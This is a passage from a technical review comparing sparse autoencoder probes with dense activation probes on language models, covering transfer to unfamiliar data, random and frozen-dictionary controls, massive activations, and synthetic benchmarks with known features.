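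The result deserves weight because the data really is different and the task is useful, but it doesn't test k-sparse probing, since the SAE probe was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with access to every latent. The main probe on raw activations was XGBoost, also built from trees. A tree splits the data on one input at a time, which suits latents much better than residual stream dimensions, whose individual values mean little. Anthropic had also found that decision trees worked better on latents than on raw activations, but worse than logistic regression on either. Trees cannot explain the whole difference, though, because Goodfire also tried logistic regression and reports the best classifier for each kind of input, and the attention probes don't share the weakness of trees on raw activations.

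A small fine-tuned language model did as well as the SAE probe at marking the exact boundaries of personal data, and better when a partial match was enough. Goodfire suggests four reasons why its SAE probes succeeded: the change of data was larger than in earlier studies, the dictionary was narrower, the labels applied to single tokens, and much of the text was Japanese. No experiment has separated the effects of these four, but the last has some support, since the SAE probes did not beat the activation probes on English alone. Goodfire's claim that earlier comparisons used only English is wrong.

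Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, report a gain in detecting false statements by Gemma-2-9B. Their probe uses 100 latents from 13 layers, chosen by how much each one pushes the model towards a wrong answer and away from the right one. The probe had an AUC of 0.929 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.804 on unfamiliar questions. HaloScope, a detector that uses dense activations, scored 0.844 and 0.789.

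The SAE probe's lead fell from 8.5 points to 1.5 on the unfamiliar questions. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain to latents being more robust to a change of data, but their probe's score fell more than HaloScope's. They also didn't train an ordinary dense probe on the same 13 layers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE from those of the layers and the selection rule. Another reason for caution is that the full method's accuracy on familiar data is 82.8% in one table and 85.6% in another.

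### Holding out whole datasets

A single unfamiliar test set can favour one method by chance. To reduce this problem, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on 16 datasets and tested them on a 17th, repeating this until each dataset had been held out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out datasets. A probe on all 131,072 latents of an SAE had a held-out AUC of 0.838.

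The SAE was applied to layer 27 and the dense probe to layer 31. The dense probe was about as accurate at layer 27, so the difference in layers doesn't explain the gap. The SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets. Its average was lower because it did far worse on a few, especially one where it identified 26% of prompts correctly and the dense probe identified 63%. Without that dataset, the gap in accuracy averaged across datasets shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.1.

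On Gemma-3-27B the order reversed, and the SAE probe was 76.2% accurate while the dense probe was 68.3% accurate. Yet Fomin also reports an AUC of 0.920 for dense probes on this model at their best layer, slightly higher than on Llama. If both dense-probe figures describe the same probe, it ranked prompts well but its cut-off was in the wrong place. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. The SAE probe's advantage on Gemma may therefore come partly from better calibration.

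Fomin also tested how well a classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with SAE latents and 86.4% with raw activations from the same layer. This counts against the sparsity hypothesis, because it suggests that SAEs represent accidental cues at least as clearly as concepts. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when a particular dataset was left out of training.

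### Why the studies disagree

| Task | Latents in the SAE probe | Tokens | Result on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | 1 to 50 | Maximum, or one fixed token | Dense probe ahead |
| Answerability | 1 to 5 | Last | No consistent winner |
| Biological weapons | All, with L1 penalty | Maximum | SAE ahead on translated text, dense slightly ahead on the human set |
| Harassment and violence | 1,000 | Maximum | SAE less robust in two of four cases |
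| Personal data | All | Each token separately | SAE ahead of other probes |
| False statements | 100, from 13 layers | Not the same for all methods | SAE slightly ahead of a different dense method |
| Malicious prompts | All | Last | Dense ahead on Llama, SAE more accurate on Gemma |

The clearest pattern is that none of the favourable results came from a probe with only a few latents. Sparse probes with up to 50 latents had mixed results at best. SAE probes did better when they could use a hundred latents or the whole dictionary, so the small number of inputs that the hypothesis relied on does not explain their gains.

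Pooling explains part of the rest, since it gives SAE probes information that a dense probe on one token may lack. It should help a lot when the evidence is scattered through a text, but little when the model has already gathered that evidence at one token. Smith and colleagues think the model had done this for harmful intent, since a probe on the token that ends the user's message did about as well as pooling.

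The evidence on SAE training data is less consistent. Adding biology text helped Anthropic and adding conversations helped DeepMind, but DeepMind saw no significant difference when it added the probing prompts. Matching the format seems to help more reliably than matching the topic.

### What a failure to transfer means

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may have learned accidental cues as well as it learned the true signal, in which case making the probe sparse would not favor the signal. Only the second explanation clearly points to a flaw in the SAE.

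Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, went further in a comment on the report, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that transfer better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested the claim that classifiers transfer better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was. Neel Nanda, who also worked on the DeepMind report, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance from SAEs. But a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad.

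Marks seems right about the comparison between sparse and dense probes, as the invented example with two latents shows. The probes on reconstructions better support Nanda's point, because they had no limit on k and still lost performance on unfamiliar prompts, which is evidence against the SAEs themselves. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests one possible cause. In its toy setting, SAEs, which compute latents in one step, failed on new combinations of familiar concepts. Sparse coding recovered them by searching for the best latents for each input. But linear probes also failed in that setting, so it does not reproduce DeepMind's result.

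Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person remove latents that look irrelevant, since this uses people's ability to interpret them. The few attempts so far have had small effects. Removing the academic formatting latent did not improve Anthropic's classifier on the human dataset. Removing the dataset-dependent latents raised Fomin's accuracy on Gemma by 0.7 points. On Llama, it barely changed the AUC because other latents carried the same information.

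Both SAEBench tests take their training and test texts from the same datasets, so k-sparse probing would give a high score to DeepMind's question-mark latent, just as it did to the latent for text length. The problem is less obvious in the answerability study. Heindrich and colleagues searched each of their five datasets separately and found a latent with an accuracy above 80% every time. A benchmark that averaged those five scores would suggest that the SAE has a latent for answerability, but the latents that worked on the other datasets were often not the ones found on SQuAD.

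## Control tests with random and damaged dictionaries

A latent can score well by tracking question marks or text length instead of the labelled concept. A high score may also depend little on what the SAE learned, because the tester uses the labels to search thousands of latents, and even among random latents a few will partly separate the two classes. To measure this effect, researchers have repeated the test after shuffling, randomising or freezing parts of an SAE.

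### A shuffled decoder and a random dictionary

Chanin made two damaged copies of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one copy, Chanin shuffled the decoder, so each latent kept its encoder weights but got another latent's decoder direction. In the other copy, all the weights were random. Its latents shared one threshold, which Chanin set to give an L0 of 124.5, close to the original's 124.7.

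The table gives averages over three evaluations, with k = 5 for both probing tests.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Matched random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench sparse probing | 85.8% | 85.7% | 74.4% |
| sae-probes | 88.1% | 88.1% | 74.5% |
| Descriptions of latents by a language model | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

RAVEL is another test in the SAEBench suite. The tester edits latents to change one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The decoder has to write the edited latents back into the residual stream.

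Shuffling the decoder lowers the RAVEL score to the level of the random dictionary but leaves both probing scores almost unchanged. The probe uses only the latents, which the encoder computes without the decoder. The difference of 0.1 points on SAEBench sparse probing is ordinary variation between repeated evaluations.

This matters because the decoder's directions are the dictionary. K-sparse probing tests whether a latent is active on the right texts, not whether its direction is related to the concept. That is enough for someone who only wants to read latents, for example in a monitor, but the score gives no direct evidence to someone who wants to steer a model by adding a latent's direction to the residual stream. An SAE's encoder and decoder normally train together, so a good encoder may usually come with a good decoder, but checking this requires synthetic data with known directions.

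### The floor under a score of 85.8%

The random dictionary's 74.4% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. Chanin calls such a score a "no-information floor" and warns that a casual user could mistake the random dictionary for a weak but meaningful SAE. As a share of the original SAE's accuracy above chance, the floor is

$$\frac{0.744-0.5}{0.858-0.5}\approx 0.68$$

So about two thirds of the apparent success, measured from 50%, requires no SAE training. Training adds the remaining 11.4 points, which eliminates 45% of the random dictionary's errors. This gain is far larger than the standard deviation between repeats, which was at most 0.8 points, so the score depends partly on what the SAE has learned. But a reader who measures from 50% would credit the SAE with about three times as much as its training contributed.

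The name "no-information floor" is slightly misleading. The random dictionary contains nothing from SAE training, but its latents are still computed from the activations of a trained language model, and the tester still uses the labels to pick five of the 16,384 latents.

These figures come from a reduced version of the test. To save computing time, Chanin used three of the suite's eight default datasets: a set of professions from Bias in Bios, a set of Amazon reviews, and AG News. None of the tasks is about human or programming languages. The original SAE scores 87.1% at k = 5 on the full test, but the random dictionary's score on that test is unknown, so it would be a mistake to subtract 74.4% from a full-test score.

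The same caution applies to sae-probes, where the original SAE scores 88.1% in this table but 80.6% on the full set of datasets. Chanin doesn't list sae-probes among the reduced tests, but probably ran it on fewer datasets too. In the table, the original SAE beats the random dictionary by 13.6 points on sae-probes, a slightly wider gap than on SAEBench sparse probing.

### How random latents can detect a concept

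A latent with random encoder weights measures the activation along a random direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. For Gemma-2-2B, $d = 2304$, so the typical size is about 0.02.

Mean-difference selection picks atypical latents, favouring those whose directions are close to the difference between the average positive and the average negative text. The closest of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.08 with that difference, and an ideal combination of the closest five reaches about 0.17.

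This alignment is still weak, but averaging a latent over as many as 128 tokens reduces the noise in its value. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than 2,304 and alignment by chance is more likely.

Scoring the probe on held-out texts does not remove this effect. A random latent that happens to point from English towards French will also detect French in new texts.

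Korznikov and colleagues conclude from their experiments that dictionary scale alone can inflate sparse probing scores, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The calculation above supports this but suggests that the effect grows slowly with dictionary size. The best of 2,304 random directions has an expected cosine of about 0.07, and the best of 65,000 has an expected cosine of about 0.09.

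PCA gives the probe far fewer candidates to choose from than a wide SAE does, but this difference probably explains only a small part of the SAE's lead. The estimate is rough because it ignores the latents' thresholds and treats PCA's directions as random, which they are not.

### Training an SAE with frozen parts

Chanin randomised an SAE that Google had already trained. Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed part of an SAE at random values and trained the rest around it. They built three such baselines:

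- In the frozen decoder SAE, the decoder's directions keep their random starting values and the encoder learns to use them.
- In the soft-frozen decoder SAE, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the code pulls back any direction that has moved further.
- In the frozen encoder SAE, the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

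The researchers got the idea for the soft-frozen version from watching a normal SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. The researchers suspected that SAEs reconstruct activations well mainly by making small adjustments to random directions.

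They trained each version on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, then evaluated it with SAEBench sparse probing. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| | Gemma layer 12, k = 1 | Gemma layer 12, k = 5 | Gemma layer 19, k = 1 | Gemma layer 19, k = 5 | Llama layer 16, k = 1 | Llama layer 16, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
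| Fully trained | 72.1% | 84.9% | 80.6% | 90.0% | 76.6% | 87.4% |
| Frozen decoder | 69.2% | 79.7% | 73.0% | 81.8% | 68.9% | 77.1% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 65.9% | 72.3% | 75.8% | 82.3% | 75.2% | 84.8% |
| Frozen encoder | 63.8% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 81.2% | 71.3% | 79.8% |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and they summarise the probing result as 0.69 against 0.72. Those are the scores of the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE at layer 12 with k = 1. The gap is smaller for JumpReLU SAEs at the same layer, at about one point, but the frozen decoder is 7.6 points behind at layer 19 and 7.7 points behind on Llama.

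The word "match" is also too strong statistically. At k = 1, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons. The other nine are weak evidence of equality, because three seeds per version are too few to detect a modest difference reliably.

The researchers say that fully trained SAEs don't substantially outperform the baselines at k = 5, but they report no significance tests for that setting. Applying their test to the layer 12 averages gives a p-value of about 0.025 for the 5.2-point gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder, so the gap is probably not due to chance, though it may not be substantial.

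### Which half of the SAE is random

Korznikov and colleagues' main gap is only 3 points, whereas Chanin's random dictionary lost more than 11, but the two studies removed different things. A frozen-decoder SAE still has a trained encoder, which is the only half that the probe uses. Chanin's random dictionary has nothing trained except a threshold chosen to match L0.

The frozen encoder SAE is the right counterpart, because its trained decoder has no effect on the probe. At layer 12 with k = 5, it scored 11.8 points below the fully trained SAE for BatchTopK and 9.6 points below for JumpReLU. Chanin's gap of 11.4 points lies between the two. This agreement is partly luck, since the studies used different datasets, widths and L0 values, but their results do not contradict each other.

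However, a trained encoder is not enough for a good probing score, because an encoder trained with a frozen random decoder sometimes does no better than a random encoder. The frozen decoder SAE beats the frozen encoder SAE by 4 to 7 points at layer 12, but its advantage at layer 19 is at most 3 points. On Llama, the two are level for JumpReLU, and the frozen decoder SAE is more than 2 points behind for BatchTopK.

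The decoder affects the score indirectly. Freezing it during training changes what the encoder learns, but damaging it after training has no effect on the score because the encoder is already trained. The close result at layer 12 shows that an encoder can sometimes learn useful latents without a learned dictionary, but the other results do not support this as a general rule.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of 73,728 random directions having a cosine of 0.8 or more with an arbitrary feature direction is below $10^{-315}$. The decoder of a soft-frozen SAE therefore almost certainly has no direction for the labelled concept. Yet on Llama this SAE came within 1.4 points of the fully trained one at k = 1 and within 2.6 points at k = 5. An SAE can thus get a good probing score even when nearly all its decoder directions are wrong.

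At layer 12 with k = 5, however, the soft-frozen SAE scored no better than the SAE with a frozen random encoder, even though its encoder was trained and it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 48%. Tightening the limit on how far the directions could move, from a minimum cosine of 0.8 to 0.95, only lowered accuracy at k = 1 from 65.9% to 63.7%. Korznikov and colleagues don't explain why soft-freezing lowers accuracy so much more at layer 12 than on Llama, and with three seeds some of the difference may be noise.

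### The value of a learned encoder

Compared with a frozen encoder, a learned encoder adds 5 to 12 points to the score at k = 1 and 8 to 12 points at k = 5, across both SAE designs and all three layers. The frozen encoder SAEs again keep most of the accuracy above chance. For BatchTopK at layer 12, the frozen encoder SAE keeps 62% of the fully trained SAE's accuracy above chance at k = 1 and 66% at k = 5, close to the 68% for Chanin's random dictionary.

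A random encoder's high score makes differences between trained SAEs harder to interpret. Suppose two dictionaries score 80% and 82%, and a random encoder scores 73% on the same datasets. The 2-point lead is 7% of the weaker dictionary's 30-point margin over chance, but 29% of its 7-point margin over the random encoder, which is the part that reflects what the SAE learned.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen baselines on the same data, use several seeds if possible, and report the gap on each metric separately. For k-sparse probing, the frozen encoder is the most useful of the three. A random dictionary like Chanin's would probably work equally well and take much less compute, because it needs only a threshold, which Chanin set using 20,000 tokens. Each SAE in the Korznikov study took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre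 graphics card.

### SAEs on an untrained language model

A random dictionary removes only what the SAE learned, since the language model is still trained. To control for what the language model learned, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on two versions of Pythia-1B, one trained normally and one with random weights. Dense probes for the SAEBench tasks reached 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

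The random model can reach 84% because its layers scramble the information about which words a text contains without destroying it. The test then averages over the tokens, which gives something somewhat like a word count, and that is often enough to tell French from German or sports news from business news. If guessing gets 50%, the random model accounts for 34 of the 44 points by which a dense probe on the trained model beats chance. Detecting many of the test's concepts therefore requires little or nothing that a language model has to learn.

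A good SAE score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs pick out features even in transformers with random weights. Those features may be real patterns in the text that would be there even if the model were never trained.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing SAE scores across models, and the dense probes show why. If an SAE scored 80% on both the trained and random versions of Pythia-1B, it would be 14 points below the dense probe on the trained model but only 4 points below on the random one. The scores would be equal despite a large difference in how much of the available information the latents concentrate.

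### Removing the dominant direction

The controls so far test whether the probing score falls when an SAE is made worse. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) improved their SAEs by other measures, but the probing score hardly changed.

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream, at a few token positions. Early layers write them, and later layers use them to direct extra attention to particular tokens, often the first in the text. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, they are so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along one direction, the first principal component.

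This dominant direction distorts how researchers judge an SAE's reconstructions. One SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component. The direction also makes SAEs less reproducible, because an SAE can build it from many different sets of latents and each training run settles on a different set. In the worst affected models, these latents rank as the most important to the model's predictions, and most of them do not recur when researchers retrain the SAE.

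Delisle and Tan's remedy is a bypass. With $v_1$ as the first principal component and $x$ as the activation after subtracting the average, the SAE receives only the remainder:

$$x_{\text{rest}} = x-(v_1\cdot x)\,v_1$$

The removed part is then added back to the SAE's reconstruction, so the language model still receives it. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The reconstruction error outside the first principal component also fell by up to 34%.

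Delisle and Tan ran the probing test on SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews), Amazon Polarity (sentiment of product reviews), AG News (news topics) and Emotion (emotions in short texts). They fitted probes with 1, 20 and 100 latents on eight language models. They chose the latents by mutual information, which here measures how much knowing whether a latent is active reveals about the label. AG News has four classes and Emotion has six, so random guessing would average about 35% across the four datasets if the classes in each were equally common. The accuracies therefore can't be compared with those from SAEBench.

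| Input to the probe | Average accuracy, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| First principal component alone | 38–40% |
| 20 random active latents | 46–48% |
| 1 selected latent | 56–63% |
| 20 selected latents | 74–81% |
| 100 selected latents | 78–84% |
| Full activation (dense probe) | 79–86% |

These figures are for standard SAEs, with each latent averaged over up to 64 tokens. The bypass changed the average accuracy by less than one point in every model at both k = 20 and k = 100. At k = 1 it raised accuracy in three models and lowered it in five, by at most 2.6 points.

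The bypass fixed a real problem, but k-sparse probing on these datasets was unlikely to detect it, which is not necessarily a flaw in the score. A probe on the first principal component alone does little better than guessing, and removing that component from the full activation changes the dense probe's accuracy by less than 0.2 points. A direction with almost no information about the labels can dominate an SAE's reconstruction error without affecting the latents that detect sentiment or news topics.

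Delisle and Tan picked their 20 random latents from a trained SAE without using the labels, so this control differs from Chanin's random dictionary. Choosing 20 latents by their relation to the labels instead raises accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Most latents in a good dictionary should have nothing to do with sentiment, so 20 random ones should do badly, and the large gain does not show that the search creates the score. Measuring how much of the gain comes from learned latents would require the same search in a random dictionary, which Delisle and Tan did not run.

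The choice of tokens mattered in one case, when 20 latents were read at the last token only. There the bypass raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 61.8% on Pythia-160M and from 67.7% to 69.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B. It changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on the other six models. The dominant direction may therefore occasionally lower accuracy in tests that read only one token, such as sae-probes.

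The selection rule could also matter. Delisle and Tan's probes use latents selected by mutual information, which here depends only on whether a latent is active. The SAEBench tests favour latents with large values, and the latents that reconstruct massive activations can have very large ones, so those tests may be more exposed to the problem. The risk is probably small for the Gemma Scope SAEs behind many of the published scores, since Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first principal component barely changed how well those SAEs appeared to reconstruct activations.

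## Tests on synthetic data with known features

On synthetic data, unlike on a language model, researchers know the true features. They can measure how well each trained SAE recovered those features and check whether probing ranks the SAEs in the same order. A random dictionary can't show whether the higher-scoring of two trained SAEs has the better dictionary, because it only shows how high a probing score can be without SAE training.

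### The SynthSAEBench-16k model

Many SAE papers include a toy model, but these are usually small and differ from paper to paper. *SynthSAEBench* provides a larger, standard model, SynthSAEBench-16k, with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. That many directions can't all be perpendicular, and the cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. By the paper's estimate, a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

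The most common feature is active 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05% of the time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 family trees in which every parent has four children, down to the great-grandchildren. A child can be active only when its parent is, just as a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs, and at most one of the four siblings is active at a time. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.

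The program draws one activation in four steps.

1. Draw a random number for every feature from a bell curve, with weak correlations between features. A feature becomes active if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features.
2. Switch off every child whose parent is inactive. If several siblings are still active, keep one at random. The thresholds roughly compensate for these losses, so features keep their intended rates.
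3. Give each active feature a strength, on average between 4 and 5, and make a child stronger or weaker in line with its parent.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a fixed offset.

In a formula, the activation is

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\,d_i+b$$

where $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $c_i$ its strength (zero if it is inactive) and $b$ the offset. On average 34 features are active at once. The SAE trains on $x$ alone and never has access to the directions.

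*SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features in the synthetic data, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE of this size should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

### Two measures of recovery

GT-MCC measures whether the dictionary's directions are right. (GT stands for ground truth and MCC for mean correlation coefficient, although the measure is an average of cosines.) An algorithm pairs every latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs:

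$$\text{GT-MCC}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left|w_j\cdot d_{m(j)}\right|$$

$L$ is the number of latents, $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ scaled to length 1, and $m(j)$ is the feature paired with latent $j$. A perfect dictionary scores 1, while a random one scores at most about 0.15 because a random direction's similarity to its closest feature is typically no higher than that.

GT-F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and averages the F1 scores:

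$$\text{GT-F1}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{2P_jR_j}{P_j+R_j}$$

$P_j$ and $R_j$ are latent $j$'s precision and recall as a detector of its feature. Any value above zero counts as active, however small.

GT-MCC depends only on the decoder, while GT-F1 depends mainly on the encoder, and the two can rank SAEs differently. Chanin found that GT-F1 fell steadily as L0 rose in four of five architectures, because more active latents produced more false positives. GT-MCC levelled off or rose gently over the same range.

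### The validity test

Chanin, who also co-wrote *SynthSAEBench*, trained 35 SAEs on this model, using five architectures at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. Four of the architectures are the standard ReLU design, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, without a separate encoder.

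The 92 probing tasks take the place of labelled text. Some test whether a single feature, such as number 1,347, is active. Others test combinations of two or three features, such as whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active. The combinations stand in for human concepts that match no single feature. "The letter L", for instance, might cover both a capital L feature and a lowercase one.

Each task has up to 1,024 training activations and 3,000 test activations, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Some tasks use only the first 4,096 features, which the SAE has room for, some use only rarer features that it has no room for, and some mix both. The tasks with only rarer features are a negative control, because an SAE should not get credit for features it has no latents for.

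The results are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the SAEs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Features in the task | GT-MCC, k = 1 | GT-MCC, k = 4 | GT-MCC, k = 16 | GT-F1, k = 1 | GT-F1, k = 4 | GT-F1, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
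| Several common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Common and rare features mixed | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| Several rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

For features within the SAE's capacity, probing scores correlate with GT-MCC at 0.48 to 0.87, so SAEs with better decoder directions generally got better probing scores. The probe never uses the decoder, and shuffling a trained SAE's decoder leaves its probing score unchanged. The correlation evidently arises because normally trained SAEs with good encoders tend to have good decoders too.

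K-sparse probing also did better than the two other SAEBench tests that Chanin could check this way, both of which delete latents and measure the effect on probes. One had no correlation with GT-MCC at its usual setting. The other's correlation was 0.65 when it deleted 10 latents and −0.64 when it deleted 500.

In Chanin's appendix charts, only the results for k = 16 use all 35 SAEs, and those for other values of k use 15. If the same is true of the table, the correlation of 0.48 at k = 1 could be due to chance, since with 15 SAEs a correlation has to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

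L0 could also account for part of the agreement. GT-MCC tends to rise with L0, and so did probing scores in several of the experiments on language models. Two measures that both rise with L0 will correlate across a panel with seven L0 levels, even if probing scores don't show which of two architectures is better at the same L0. Chanin doesn't report correlations at a fixed L0, although researchers usually compare architectures that way.

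### Why probing forgives latents that are active too often

The correlations with GT-F1 are weaker, and for single common features at k = 16 the correlation is slightly negative. Both GT-F1 and the probe depend on when latents are active, but Chanin attributes the weak agreement to the probe setting its own cut-off, which GT-F1 cannot do.

If a latent's encoder direction matches its feature exactly, the latent's activation is about 4.5 when the feature is active. When only the feature's closest neighbour is active, the overlap between their directions produces an activation of about 0.15 × 4.5, or 0.7, unless the encoder's offset removes it. GT-F1 counts this as a false positive, but a probe with a cut-off at 2 does not.

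Balanced test sets make probing even more lenient. For example, a feature might be active in 1% of activations, and a latent might be active in all of those and in 1% of the others.

| Measure | Positives | Negatives | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on 10,000 natural activations | 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 1,500 | 1,500 | 15 | 99.5% |

The latent is wrong in half of the cases where it is active, yet its accuracy is almost perfect. A person who looked at random examples of those cases would find the latent unreliable. The SAEBench probing tests also use balanced or fairly balanced classes, so they miss the same problem for labels that are rare in ordinary text.

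### Saturation

At k = 16, nearly every trained SAE detected single common features with accuracy above 0.99. Their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so SAEs of very different quality got almost the same probing score. Their ranking by probing score therefore depends on differences of a fraction of a percentage point, which is probably why the correlation for single features drops from 0.76 at k = 4 to 0.49 at k = 16.

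Combined features show the opposite trend: their correlations rise from 0.48 to 0.87. A single latent often can't represent a combination. If the label is "feature A or feature B" and the two are equally common and rarely active together, even a perfect latent for A scores only about 75%, so every good SAE hits the same limit at k = 1. With more latents, the score can depend on how well the SAE represents each part.

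The best k therefore depends on whether a label matches one feature or several, which nobody knows for a language model. Average SAEBench sparse probing scores at k = 1 and k = 5 are mostly between 70% and 90%, far from saturation. But those averages include easy tasks that contribute little to the ranking because all SAEs do well on them.

### Features the SAE has no room for

In the standard model, the negative control mostly worked as intended. Probing scores for single rare features had correlations between 0.01 and 0.23 with GT-MCC. Their correlations with GT-F1 were clearly negative, down to −0.58, so SAEs with more accurate latents tended to be worse at detecting features outside their capacity. This may be because SAEs with a low GT-F1 often have a high L0, and having more latents active gives the probe more incidental information about a missing feature.

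The control weakened when Chanin changed the synthetic model. The correlations are between GT-MCC and the probing score for single rare features at k = 16, across the trained SAEs, three damaged SAEs and a perfect dictionary.

| Synthetic model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Features active half as often | 0.13 |
| Standard | 0.23 |
| Strengths 2.5 times as variable | 0.67 |
| Features active 1.5 times as often | 0.73 |

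Chanin concludes that the control depends on how often features are active. When rare features are active often enough, the probe can detect them through latents for common features that often occur with them. For example, a rare child feature is active only when its parent is. This explanation fits the last row but not the third, because more variable strengths do not make features active more often. Also, with only nine SAEs for each altered model, a correlation of 0.67 is barely distinguishable from chance.

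If the effect is real, it matters for tests on language models. Even if a dictionary has no latent for surgeons, a probe could still detect surgeons' biographies through latents for hospitals and medical degrees, and at k = 16 it can combine up to 16 such latents.

### The gap between SAEs and supervised probes

In *SynthSAEBench*, dense probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached about 0.88. The two averages don't cover exactly the same features. The probes' average has one score for each of the 4,096 most common features. The SAE's average has one score for each latent, based on the feature it matches best, which favours the SAE because a feature can count more than once and any feature the SAE missed is left out. The probes had a different advantage, because each one's threshold was tuned to maximise its F1, while SAE latents counted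 as active at any value above zero. The size of the gap under equal conditions is unknown.

Newer SAEs have closed this gap. In a 2026 post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes having Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, repeatedly propose changes to the SAE and test them on the benchmark. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and GT-MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes was a two-pass encoder, which computes the latents, subtracts their reconstruction from the activation and uses the remainder to correct the latents.

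In a comment on the post, Bart Bussmann, first author on the paper that introduced Matryoshka SAEs, reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which switches off active latents that contribute little to the reconstruction, about a third of those active. This suggests that much of the original gap came from latents that were active too often, the fault that k-sparse probing does not penalize. It also shows that SAEs can score above 0.974 on this measure.

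These gains may be specific to one synthetic model. Chanin suspects that Claude tuned the SAE too closely to SynthSAEBench-16k, and attempts to confirm the gains on language models with SAEBench were inconclusive. In those tests, the two-pass encoder seemed to fail at the setting that had worked best on synthetic data.

GT-MCC remained well below 1 even in the improved SAE. Chanin also trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths, equivalent to having a perfect encoder, and its GT-MCC was only about 0.87. This is probably because the features left out still affect the activations. If a parent feature has a latent but its children don't, adding a little of the children's directions to the parent's latent lowers the reconstruction error, so training moves the latent away from the parent's true direction.

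*SynthSAEBench* presents the gap in F1 as a reproduction of the gap between SAE probes and dense probes on language models. Features in the synthetic model are directions by construction, so the paper attributes the gap to the SAEs rather than to a failure of the superposition hypothesis. That conclusion is fair for the synthetic gap, but the two gaps are less comparable than they appear. SAE probes on language models have lower accuracy and AUC than dense probes, whereas on synthetic data a probe on 16 latents already has an accuracy above 0.99 for common features, so a dense probe could barely improve on it.

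False alarms on rare features are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap on language models, although they account for much of the gap on synthetic data. More plausible causes are concepts that the dictionary is too small to include and labels that don't correspond to any small set of features.

### Other synthetic models

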